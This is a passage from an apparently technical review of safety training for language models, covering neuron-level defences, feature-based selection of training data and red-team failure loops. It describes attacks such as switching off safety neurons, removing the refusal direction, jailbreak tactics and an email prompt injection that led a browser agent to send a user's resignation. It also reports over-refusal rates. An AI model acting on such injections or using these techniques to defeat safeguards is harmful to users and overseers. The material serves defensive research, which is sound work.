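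Other abilities changed little. The largest losses were 3.7 points on the ARC science questions in Llama-3-8B and 3.2 points on MMLU in Llama-3.2-3B. Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% on 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The models had trained on XSTest's other 150 harmless prompts, so they might refuse more often on questions from another source that look dangerous but are harmless.

### NeuronGuard

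Addition by Subtraction is a separate round of training on a finished model, while *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) runs while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task. It trains a probe at each layer on 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, then switches off the 5% of neurons with the largest positive weights. It repeats the search every 200 steps so that it also switches off neurons that refusal has recently come to depend on.

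For each harmful prompt, NeuronGuard runs the model twice, once intact and once with the selected neurons off. The safety loss has three terms:

refusal loss (intact) + refusal loss (neurons off) + KL( output with neurons off ‖ output when intact )

The first two terms train the model to give a standard refusal in both conditions. The third, a KL divergence, penalizes differences between the model's outputs in the two conditions. Both outputs come from the model being trained, so this term does not keep the model close to the original.

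The safety loss and the task loss often call for opposite changes to the weights. When their gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, meaning that g₁ · g₂ is negative, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Suppose g₁ is (2, 1) and g₂ is (−1, 0). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. The correction subtracts (2, 0) from g₁ and leaves (0, 1), which no longer conflicts with g₂. Choosing at random which vector to correct prevents the correction from always applying to the same goal.

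Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks. After the models were trained on film reviews, removing their safety neurons led to harmful answers in 81–89% of cases without a defence and in 2–4% with NeuronGuard. With NeuronGuard, five jailbreak methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, succeeded at most 1% of the time. Without it, they succeeded 15–35% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on the reviews by 1 to 3 percentage points. Accuracy fell more in school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 65% to 58%.

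Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, in the Llama model:

| Version | Success after neuron removal | Average success of five jailbreaks | Film-review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 25.4% | 93% |
| Refusal training only | 71% | 8.6% | 92% |
| Neurons off, but no KL penalty | 78% | 10.6% | 89% |
| No gradient projection | 80% | 12.2% | 59% |
| Full NeuronGuard | 4% | 0.8% | 92% |

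Refusal training alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement against jailbreaks. Switching neurons off without the KL penalty did no better than refusal training, even against neuron removal. This is hard to reconcile with Addition by Subtraction, which works without such a penalty. Gao and colleagues conclude that every part is necessary, but they do not explain why a rule for combining gradients should determine whether refusal survives neuron removal.

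They also offer a mathematical guarantee. If a layer has s safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each independently with probability α, the chance of exploiting at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If an attack has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each of 20 neurons, it has an 88% chance of succeeding on at least one. If the defence puts half of the neurons out of reach, that chance falls to 65%. The proof shows that this difference lowers the upper bound on the attack success rate, provided that the KL penalty is small enough. But the calculation treats neurons that were off during training as out of reach, and all of them are on in the released model, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

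NeuronGuard requires full control of the fine-tuning, so it cannot help someone who has only API access or who releases a model without further training. Gao and colleagues also did not test over-refusal, which is a more serious gap. The safety loss uses only harmful prompts, and the harmless ones are used only to train the probes. The trained model might well refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds, even if it can still classify film reviews.

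### Freezing neurons or switching them off

SafeNeuron, an earlier method from 2026, freezes the safety neurons during preference training but leaves them active. This is meant to make the other neurons learn to refuse as well. But if the frozen neurons already produce a refusal, training does less to build a second mechanism.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces SafeNeuron's published results. On Qwen2.5-7B, 245 of 313 attacks succeeded after neuron removal with ordinary preference training, compared with 183 with SafeNeuron. SafeNeuron reduced successful attacks much more on the 14-billion-parameter version, from 255 to 56, but did not reduce them on Gemma-7B. Xie and colleagues give identical figures for SafeNeuron on these models, so the two papers should not count as independent tests of it.

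Mask2Shield switches the neurons off instead, but only on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, all neurons stay on, and training penalises any departure from the original model's answers. Training on 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts reduced successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 279 to 35.

Ying and colleagues also ran a stronger random control than Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did, because they chose neurons for training with one search and for the attack with another. These are the numbers of successful attacks out of 313:

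| Neurons switched off during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 225 | 120 |
| Random neurons | 209 | 217 | 103 |
| Safety neurons | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The choice of neurons matters, and a match between the two searches cannot fully explain why. The penalty on harmless prompts also matters. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B was just as resistant to attack, but 73 of its 100 answers to mathematics problems contained refusal wording.

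Mask2Shield switches off its whole set of neurons at once and still works well, which seems to contradict the case for gradual removal. The smaller size of its set may explain why. Ying and colleagues switched off between 2,500 and 4,000 neurons in these three models, a much smaller share than the 5% in Addition by Subtraction, so their models probably lost less general ability at the start.

### Has refusal spread or only moved?

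A trained model could still refuse without its old safety neurons because refusal now depends on a different small set. To check for this, researchers have to repeat the search for safety neurons on the trained model. All the attack results above for Addition by Subtraction and Mask2Shield come from a repeated search, so refusal has not simply moved to a new set that the same search can easily find.

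To test a more persistent attacker, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko extended their attack from 5 rounds to 15, which removes about 15% of the neurons searched. The trained models' harm scores rose from 0.23 to 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.33 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.13 to 0.29 in Qwen-3-4B and from 0.11 to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Without this training, the models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81 after only 5 rounds.

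Low scores after such heavy removal may reflect damage rather than safety, because a model that writes nonsense gives no harmful help. Ying and colleagues checked this in a defended Llama-3.2-1B. Removing 5% of its feed-forward neurons left 68% of its answers intelligible, and removing 10% left none. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not report whether their models still wrote intelligibly after 15 rounds.

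Xie and colleagues measured most directly how widely refusal is spread across neurons. Their method, distributed safety alignment, switches off the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal and, at each step, a random 15% of the remaining activations. The random part is meant to stop refusal from concentrating in another small group of neurons. They then repeatedly found and removed the most important refusal neurons until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original Qwen2.5-7B and 8,004 in the trained version.

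The model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, so the share rose from 0.03% to 1.5%. Refusal depended on many more neurons than before, but they were still a small part of the network. Refusal can remain after the threshold is reached. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues removed 10,191 neurons, and only 39 of 313 attacks succeeded. With about 3,700 neurons removed, the model kept its general ability and still answered every harmless test question, so its resistance at that level was not due to a failure to produce coherent text.

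Training may be able to make refusal depend on more neurons without switching any off. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, 279 attacks succeeded before training and 9 after the full method, which combines two kinds of disruption. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and versions with only one kind of disruption, left between 21 and 38 successful attacks. Ying and colleagues had found that training without switching neurons off left more than 200 in two smaller Qwen models. Xie and colleagues used over three times as many harmful prompts and a learning rate 20 times higher, so intensive safety training may spread refusal by itself. If so, switching neurons off could be most useful when examples are few or the training has to be gentle.

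Training can spread refusal over more neurons without spreading it over more directions. Many neurons can push the residual stream in the same direction, and removing that direction cancels the effect of them all. After Xie and colleagues' training, removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B still let 289 of 313 attacks succeed, compared with 299 before training. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number of successful attacks fell from 133 to 17. Addition by Subtraction did much better on this test in three of its four models, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

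Coalson and Hong find a direction on which refusal depends, remove it during training, and teach the model to refuse without it. In each later round, they find another such direction and remove it along with all the earlier ones, so the model has to learn a new way to refuse. Six jailbreak methods succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the resulting models, which still complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts.

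Most of these tests assume an attacker who removes parts of the model but does not train it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, and Ying and colleagues claim no resistance to retraining. This is a large gap, because anyone who can edit published weights can also train them. Even harmless training might undo the protection, since fine-tuning on school mathematics reversed almost all of SN-Tune's gains. NeuronGuard preserves refusal while a model learns a new task, but only when the developer runs that training and includes the safety loss.

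## How can internal features choose training examples?

A set of training examples can be used on any model with an ordinary training algorithm, whereas a list of safety neurons is useful only for the model in which researchers found it or close relatives with the same layout. Some researchers therefore use what they find inside a model to choose training examples, and let the algorithm determine which weights change. They work mostly with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers can also choose examples using gradients or the model's own failures.

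Large training sets contain many examples that teach much the same thing, and SAE features can be used to detect this. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) went through a pool of general instructions and kept each example that activated a feature not activated by any example already chosen. They trained Llama-2-13B on 3,000 of the 70,000 examples in one pool and tested it on instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word three times. The model followed 51.0% of them, compared with 52.0% after training on the whole pool.

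On a second pool, Alpaca, the method scored 43.7%, but choosing the 3,000 longest instructions scored 43.3%. The two rules are similar because longer texts activate more features. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.92 between text length and the number of activated features in Alpaca.

Their rule treats all features alike, so it can select an example just because it activates a feature for an unusual punctuation mark. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) uses SAE activations to find examples that suit a particular task, but it too deals with general instruction tuning. Safety training requires a way to identify the features that matter for safety.

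### Scoring features by how often they fire

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built Less is Safer (LIS), a training set of 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests, and half are harmless requests that look harmful. They chose the harmful ones from TRIDENT-Edge, a collection of about 19,000.

They first ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and a public SAE with 131,072 features. A feature fires on a prompt if it is active at any token. They then compared how often each feature fires on the safety data and on Alpaca:

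score = log( p_safety / (1 − p_safety) ) − log( p_general / (1 − p_general) )

Here p_safety and p_general are the shares of safety and general prompts on which the feature fires, and each term is the log-odds that it fires. The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A feature that fires on 10% of the safety prompts and 1% of the general ones scores −2.20 − (−4.60) = 2.40. One that fires on 50% and 41% scores 0 − (−0.36) = 0.36. Both gaps are 9 percentage points, but the first feature is ten times as common in the safety data as in the general data, while the second is only about 1.2 times as common. The score therefore favours rare features that appear almost exclusively in harmful requests. Features for biological weapons and pornography scored above 15, while one for punctuation scored −7.3.

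However, the size of the score affects the selection only by breaking ties. LIS counts every feature with a positive score as a safety feature, and a plain difference in percentages would be positive for the same features.

### Counting new features per word

The next step picks prompts one at a time. Each time, it takes the prompt with the highest value of

new safety features / number of words

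where a new feature is one that none of the prompts chosen so far activates. Suppose prompt A has 20 words and activates 12 new features, while prompt B has 200 words and activates 40. A rule that only counted features would take B. Per word, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2, so LIS takes A. If B shares 8 of its features with A, B's count then falls to 32 and its score to 0.16.

Without the division, the rule would keep choosing long prompts, which in safety data are often jailbreaks, and the model would train on few short, direct requests. The LIS rule ranked a 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud eighth, because it activated features for legal loopholes, financial misconduct and human rights abuses. It ranked a 212-word request 18,773rd, because most of the text was background and the harmful part repeated a single theme, the justification of violent protests.

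Dividing by length also has the drawback of favoring shorter prompts, when longer ones would cover more features in a dataset limited by number of prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues define diversity as the number of safety features covered, so their rule gives up some diversity. If it works better than plain counting, something besides coverage must also matter.

### Does selection by features beat random choice?

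To test the rule, Li, Yu and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts in five different ways from the same pool, TRIDENT-Core. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. These are the percentages of unsafe answers afterwards:

| How prompts were chosen | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | S-Eval, direct requests | SALAD-Bench, direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
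| At random | 24.3 | 19.7 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Fewest safety features | 26.4 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Spread across clusters of similar text | 24.4 | 17.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Most new features | 16.9 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Most new features per word | 17.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

The LIS rule, in the last row, beat random choice on all four tests and on two others. On SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, it halved the rate of unsafe answers. It also beat a method that groups prompts by text similarity and draws from every group, so the features provided something that text comparison did not.

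The case for feature coverage is much weaker on direct requests. Choosing prompts with the fewest safety features worked almost as well as the LIS rule, and choosing those with the most new features worked worse than random choice. Prompt length could explain both results, because the two rules that did best on direct requests both favour short prompts, which look more like direct requests. Li, Yu and colleagues did not compare the selected prompts with random prompts of the same length, which would have shown how much the features add.

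The advantage on jailbreaks may also depend on light training. This experiment used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which the researchers chose partly because it "clearly highlights the differences in the data". Their main experiments used a learning rate ten times higher and training sets twice as large. With those settings, only 2.5% of answers to SALAD-Bench jailbreaks were unsafe after training on a random sample from the same pool, compared with 10.0% after light training on examples chosen by feature selection.

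### LIS wins on balance, not on safety

The main experiments compared the complete LIS set with other safety datasets in two models. The figures below are averages over six tests of unsafe answers and five tests of over-refusal, calculated from the published scores:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
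| LIS (2,400) | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Random from TRIDENT-Edge (2,400) | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| Random from TRIDENT-Core (2,400) | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| All of WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Models trained on random samples from TRIDENT-Edge gave about half as many unsafe answers as models trained on LIS, but they refused about twice as many harmless requests. LIS scored highest on the researchers' overall measure, an F1 score that weights safety and answering harmless requests equally. On Llama, LIS scored 82.3, the random TRIDENT-Edge sample 64.3, and all of WildJailbreak 79.4. A developer who worried much more about harmful answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer TRIDENT-Edge. The harmless test prompts are deliberately difficult, so these models would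 refuse ordinary questions far less often than they refused these prompts.

The better balance comes from the harmless half of the LIS data. TRIDENT contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't teach a model when not to refuse. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 harmful requests chosen by the LIS rule, with no harmless ones, only 2.1% of answers were unsafe, but over-refusal rose to 56.5%. Training on 2,400 of the harmless requests alone led to 27.4% unsafe answers and 18.1% over-refusal. These results support Bianchi and colleagues' suspicion that their models refused too much because the training data contained too few harmless prompts that looked harmful.

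Li, Yu and colleagues do not discuss how the experiment with harmful requests alone compares with random selection. When Llama was trained in the same way on a random sample of the same size from TRIDENT-Edge, it gave 2.3% unsafe answers and had an over-refusal rate of 52.0%. Under the conditions of the main experiments, choosing harmful requests by their features therefore made Llama hardly any safer than choosing them at random, and it increased over-refusal slightly.

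### Writing harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless half of LIS starts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Li, Yu and colleagues scored features again, this time comparing OR-Bench with Alpaca, and chose 1,200 prompts by the number of new features per word. They then had language models make each one harder:

1. A generator rewrites the prompt so that it looks riskier.
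2. A safety classifier checks the new version. If it raises no objection, the generator tries again.
3. If the classifier objects, a judge model decides whether the request is really harmful. If it is, the generator revises the prompt using the judge's explanation.
4. Once a request looks harmful to the classifier but harmless to the judge, another model writes an answer that helps with the legitimate part and avoids or warns about the rest.

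One original prompt asked for help writing a strongly worded message to a public figure. The first rewrite asked how to track an official's private schedule, and the judge rejected it as stalking. The second asked how to follow the official's upcoming public appearances to voice disapproval, and the judge accepted it. A professional safety reviewer found 91% of 200 sampled requests suitable.

These examples also change how a model responds to jailbreaks. About 65% of the answers in the harmless half end with a sentence such as "I hope this helps". The Llama model trained on LIS ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval jailbreaks this way, while models trained only on harmful requests never did. It had evidently learned to help with part of a suspicious request instead of refusing all of it. When asked for a story about forging identity documents, for example, it offered advice on characters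 and plot but declined to describe forgery techniques.

Li, Yu and colleagues regard this as learning where the boundary between harmful and harmless content lies. It may also be riskier, because a partial answer can more easily include something harmful than a refusal can. On S-Eval jailbreaks, 12.5% of the Llama model's answers were unsafe after training on LIS, compared with 8.1% after training on random TRIDENT-Edge examples. For Qwen, the figures were 26.2% and 13.4%.

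### Do the features have to be about safety?

Most of the features that LIS treats as safety features probably have little to do with safety. Of the 77,291 features that fire on TRIDENT-Edge, 54,390 have a positive score. Even among the 50 highest-scoring features, Li, Yu and colleagues classed ten as generic, including one for pedicures and beauty treatments. Some generic features qualify because of the style of the safety data. Harmful prompts often involve academic role-play, for instance, so a feature for university posts fires on them more often than on Alpaca. Others may qualify because of length, since almost any feature will fire on a larger share of the harmful prompts if they are longer than Alpaca's.

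To see whether a cleaner list would work better, the researchers had a language model read short descriptions of 129,130 features and mark those related to safety. It marked 11,470, of which 8,718 activate on TRIDENT-Edge. The list based on the frequency score had included 86% of those 8,718, but safety-related features made up only 14% of that list.

Rebuilding LIS with the marked features alone left unsafe answers in Llama at 4.4% but raised over-refusal from 27.7% to 39.1%. In Qwen, unsafe answers fell from 9.7% to 8.9%, and over-refusal rose from 15.9% to 18.8%. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that the marked features suit harmful requests well but harmless ones poorly, whereas frequency scores adapt to each dataset. That may be right, but rebuilding the set also meant generating new harmless requests and answers, which could have affected the result if they differed from the originals.

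The readable meanings of the features did not improve the dataset. The better version relies only on how often features fire, and their meanings mainly help people check what the method has found. Li, Yu and colleagues argue that including a few irrelevant features does less harm than missing risks. Their 1,200 harmful requests activate 91.7% of the marked safety features, compared with 70.8% for a random sample of the same size.

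In another test, the researchers trained the SAE further on safety text and repeated the whole procedure. The new dataset shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with the original but achieved a similar balance, with an F1 score of 79.4 instead of 82.3 on Llama and 88.0 instead of 87.1 on Qwen. Very different selections can evidently work about equally well, as can different sets of neurons, so it is unclear whether features were needed to choose the harmless prompts. Putting randomly chosen OR-Bench prompts through the same rewriting process would answer this, but the researchers did not try it.

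### Choosing examples that activate a useful feature

Instead of covering many features, a developer can concentrate on the few that help most with a task. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, call their version Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS). They tested it on mathematics, summarisation and translation, and did not apply it to safety. It works in three steps:

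1. Find features that are active on most examples of the task, for instance on at least 80%, at a fixed position such as the end of the prompt.
2. Amplify each of these features while the model performs the task, and keep the feature that improves performance most.
3. Rank all the available training examples by how strongly they activate that feature, and train on the top half.

The second step is a test of cause. If feature f has activation a and direction d, amplifying it changes the model's internal state h to

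new h = h + a × d

which doubles the feature's contribution. The effect of the feature is the average change in the task score. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, amplifying one feature in layer 14 raised the mathematics score by 12 points. The same feature came first when Shi, Wu and colleagues repeated the search with two other sets of mathematics problems, so it was not peculiar to one dataset.

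They then trained base models on selected halves of a pool of 93,700 mathematics problems with solutions. These are the percentages of test problems that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| Model | Before training | Random half | IGDS half | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 40.8 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 58.7 | 61.1 | 60.8 |

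Gemma scored 5.6 points higher when trained on the half of the data selected by IGDS than when trained on all of it. In the two larger models, the advantage was only 0.8 and 0.3 points, and 0.8 points is four problems on the 500-problem test. IGDS had a larger advantage over a random half, a comparison that keeps the amount of data the same, but this also shrank from 8.6 points in Gemma to 5.0 in Llama and 2.4 in Qwen. In summarisation, IGDS scored about the same as training on all the data in all three models. In translation, it did better by 2.2 points in Gemma and by less than 1 point in the others.

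Shi, Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains were small in Qwen because they had SAEs for only 7 of its 36 layers, but Llama's gain over the full data was not much larger even with an SAE for every layer. The effect of amplifying a feature also does not predict the benefit of training on examples that activate it. Amplifying the best translation feature raised Qwen's score by 8.3 points, but training on the examples that activated it most gave only half a point more than training on random ones.

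It is also unclear what the mathematics feature does. Amplifying it made the model write words such as "answer" and "final" more often, so the feature might partly reflect a habit of ending with a clearly stated answer. That habit helps when a test's scoring depends on finding such an answer, so some of Gemma's improvement might be in presentation rather than mathematics.

The method works best when it ranks examples by a single feature. Using the top three features lowered Gemma's score from 37.8% to 37.2%, and using the top five lowered it to 31.8%, slightly below the score from training on all the data. Skipping the amplification test and using every frequently active feature gave 33.0%.

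### Writing examples for missing features

Both LIS's choice of harmful requests and IGDS depend on the examples that already exist. If a pool contains no request about, say, cheating in an exam, no selection rule can add one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use features to find such gaps and then write examples to fill them. Their measure of coverage is

coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in a reference collection

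A language model reads the ten pieces of text that activate each feature most strongly, then decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. For toxicity detection, two human reviewers later checked a sample of features and agreed that 84% of those the model had chosen were relevant.

For each missing feature, a language model writes a few candidate examples from the feature's description. The SAE measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature. The method then shows the model one strong and one weak example, asks for more like the strong one, and keeps those that pass a threshold. For one feature that responded to questions about which banks or houses would be easiest to rob, the model wrote a question about stealing from a rich neighbour.

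The experiment closest to safety training concerned toxicity detection, in which a version of Llama-3.1-8B labels user messages as toxic or harmless. Li, Wu and colleagues found 214 missing features and kept 200 new examples. They tested the classifier on 2,853 real messages, 7.3% of them toxic. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every toxic message above every harmless one and about 7% if it ranks them at random:

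| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0% |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.6% |
| Written to cover clusters of similar activations | 45.6% |
| Written for randomly chosen SAE features | 50.6% |
| Best of seven other methods of writing examples | 58.8% |
| Written for missing relevant features | 62.6% |

The improvement over randomly chosen features is large. The lead over the best other method is less certain, because the scores varied by about 4 points between runs. The gain over the baseline is also hard to interpret, because the researchers give the same baseline for a second experiment that trained only the classifier's final layer. The baseline may therefore not have had the same training as the other models in the table. In that second experiment, examples for missing features scored 49.1% and the best other method scored 45.4%.

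The random control can't show that filling gaps in the dataset is what helps. The chosen features were both relevant to toxicity and missing from the dataset, while random features need not be either. Examples written for relevant features that the dataset already covered might have worked just as well, so the method would need to be compared with those too.

The evidence that breadth helps is stronger. When Li, Wu and colleagues kept the number of examples at 200 but spread them over more of the missing features, the score rose steadily. The method also tolerates labelling mistakes, as reversing 20% of the relevance labels lowered the score only from 62.6% to 59.7%. On school mathematics, however, the gains were at most 1.5 points. The researchers attribute this to their SAE covering only one layer, while the reasoning involves several.

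The toxicity results come from a classifier that only labels messages. A model that writes answers could recognise a harmful request and still comply with it, so better detection doesn't guarantee better refusals.

### Reinforcing what works or filling gaps

The results of IGDS and *Less is Enough* seem to conflict. IGDS concentrates the training data on one feature and performs worse with more, while *Less is Enough* spreads the data over hundreds of features and improves as it covers more of them. The tasks may explain the difference. Solutions to mathematics problems have a common form, and one feature might capture much of it. Toxic messages vary widely in subject, so a classifier that has learned to detect messages about robbery may still miss requests for drugs.

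The two methods also share a limitation, since neither can find a concept that the model lacks altogether. In *Less is Enough*, a missing feature is one that the dataset lacks. The SAE can find it only because the model already represents the concept when it processes the reference collection.

Safety training resembles both tasks, because the requests are as varied as toxic messages but the desired response is often the same refusal. IGDS would concentrate on a refusal feature, and the examples that activate it most would tend to be obvious harmful requests, which the model is likely to refuse already. Coalson and Hong found that successful jailbreaks weaken activity along the refusal direction, so IGDS would probably rank the most useful jailbreak examples near the bottom. Covering many features avoids this problem. The LIS experiment with light training is consistent with this, since both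 rules that selected for new features did much better on jailbreaks than random choice. But nobody has compared concentration and coverage on the same safety data.

Filling gaps in the training data can produce examples that teach the model little, because it may already handle many of the missing subjects well. For example, a model that has never seen a training example about burglary may still refuse to help with a burglary because it has learned to refuse similar requests. And if a dataset covers the feature for burglary only with direct questions, the model may still be vulnerable to the same questions inside a story.

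## How do a model's failures become training data?

A developer who starts from prompts on which the model has already failed doesn't have to guess which subjects it handles badly. Developers turn such failures into training data in a loop:

1. Collect prompts that produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. They come from human red teams, automated attackers (usually other language models) and logs of real conversations.
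2. Rank them, because some failures matter more than others.
3. Write the response the model should have given to each one.
4. Train the model on these pairs, along with ordinary data that keeps it useful.
5. Attack the new model, and put whatever still works into the next round.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for a browser agent, a model that reads webpages, clicks and types on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. OpenAI trained a second language model, the attacker model, to write these injections. A simulator runs the agent on each draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker model uses to improve the next draft. One injected email led the agent to send the user's resignation to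 the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacker model, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail".

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, trained against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

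OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That rate measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples. GPT-Red had finished its own training by then, so a version trained further against GPT-5.6 might find new weaknesses. OpenAI also found no loss of normal abilities and no sign that the model had become safer by refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement doesn't include over-refusal rates.

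### WildJailbreak, a public example

WildJailbreak, the dataset from which NeST took its direct requests, shows the same process in more detail. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers built it:

1. They took conversations that a moderation tool had flagged from two public collections of chatbot logs. They put the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept about 16,850 that produced harmful answers.
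2. They read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones, such as cloaking harm in humour. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.
3. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests, and language models rewrote them as jailbreaks using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful.
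4. Each jailbreak received the refusal written for its direct version.

The researchers also generated harmless prompts that resemble direct requests or jailbreaks, which brought the total to about 262,000. Most of the dataset therefore consists of new prompts that reuse the tactics behind real failures.

They tested the data by training Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three result columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused:

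| Safety data added | Direct requests | WildJailbreak jailbreaks | Jailbreaks from another source | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct prompts, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-like prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, direct and jailbreak | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
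| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on direct prompts did little against jailbreaks, so the training examples have to include the kind of failure the developer wants to fix. When the training data left out harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Against a model trained on the full dataset, jailbreaks from another source were eight times as likely to succeed as jailbreaks in the dataset's own style.

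### What makes a failure important?

WildJailbreak uses randomly chosen tactics. A developer who can train on only a few hundred examples may prefer to first rank the failures by severity, frequency, margin or gradient influence.

Severity measures how harmful the model's response is:

severity(x) = average harm rating of the model's answers to prompt x

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored 5, meaning it gave explicit help with a harmful request. Full instructions for shoplifting could therefore score as high as full instructions for a nerve agent. A developer worried mainly about catastrophic misuse would have to weight the subject of the request separately.

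Frequency measures how common a type of failure is:

frequency(x) = failures in the same cluster as x / all failures

If 60 of 200 failures use role-play, each of those 60 has a frequency of 0.3, the share of failures that use the same trick. This frequency reflects what people try when the failures come from user logs, but when they come from an automated attacker, it may only reflect which trick the attacker has learned to repeat.

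Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, found that ranking jailbreak attacks by success rate agreed only weakly with how much safer models became after training on them. They value each attack by its Shapley value, which is the improvement from adding it to the training set, averaged over every order in which the attacks could be added. Suppose attacks A and B are near-duplicates. Training on either improves safety by 20 points, but training on both improves it by only 22. Whichever is added first contributes 20 points and the other contributes 2, so each has a Shapley value of 11. An attack C that always adds 12 points ranks higher, although it helps less by itself. Zhou, Lu and colleagues got even better results by searching directly for the best combination of attacks.

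The margin measures how narrowly the model failed. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on models that process images, uses a simple mathematical model in which an attack succeeds if a safety score S(x) falls below a threshold τ. The score measures how far the model's activations point along a safety direction. In these terms,

margin(x) = τ − S(x)

With a threshold of 1, a failure that scores 0.9 has a margin of 0.1, and one that scores −2 has a margin of 3. Training that raises every score by 0.5 fixes the first failure but not the second. If all the failures have large margins, the attack success rate may not change even though the model has improved.

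Narrow failures are easier to fix, but some may arise by chance in a particular training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that some prompts were more dangerous than others across all the models tested, but that models trained in the same way differed in which prompts broke them. Changing the safety data altered which prompts broke the models more than repeating the training did. However, that comparison used only one alternative set of safety data, and almost all of the extra change was on WildJailbreak prompts. Even so, a developer should rank the failures again after each round of training, because training may change which prompts still work.

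### Do failures teach more than successes?

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's failures works better than training on prompts it already handles. They gave harmful prompts to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and separated the prompts each model refused from those it answered unsafely. They then used the same one-sentence refusal as the training response for every prompt, so the training sets differed only in their prompts. In all three models, training on the failures led to a lower attack success rate than training on the prompts the model had already refused.

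DataRx, their selection method, replaces this two-way division with a continuous score. It first records the model's activations on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages each set to get a "refusal centre" and a "compliance centre". For a prompt x and an answer y, it then computes

R(x, y) = average over layers of [ cos(h, refusal centre) − cos(h, compliance centre) ]

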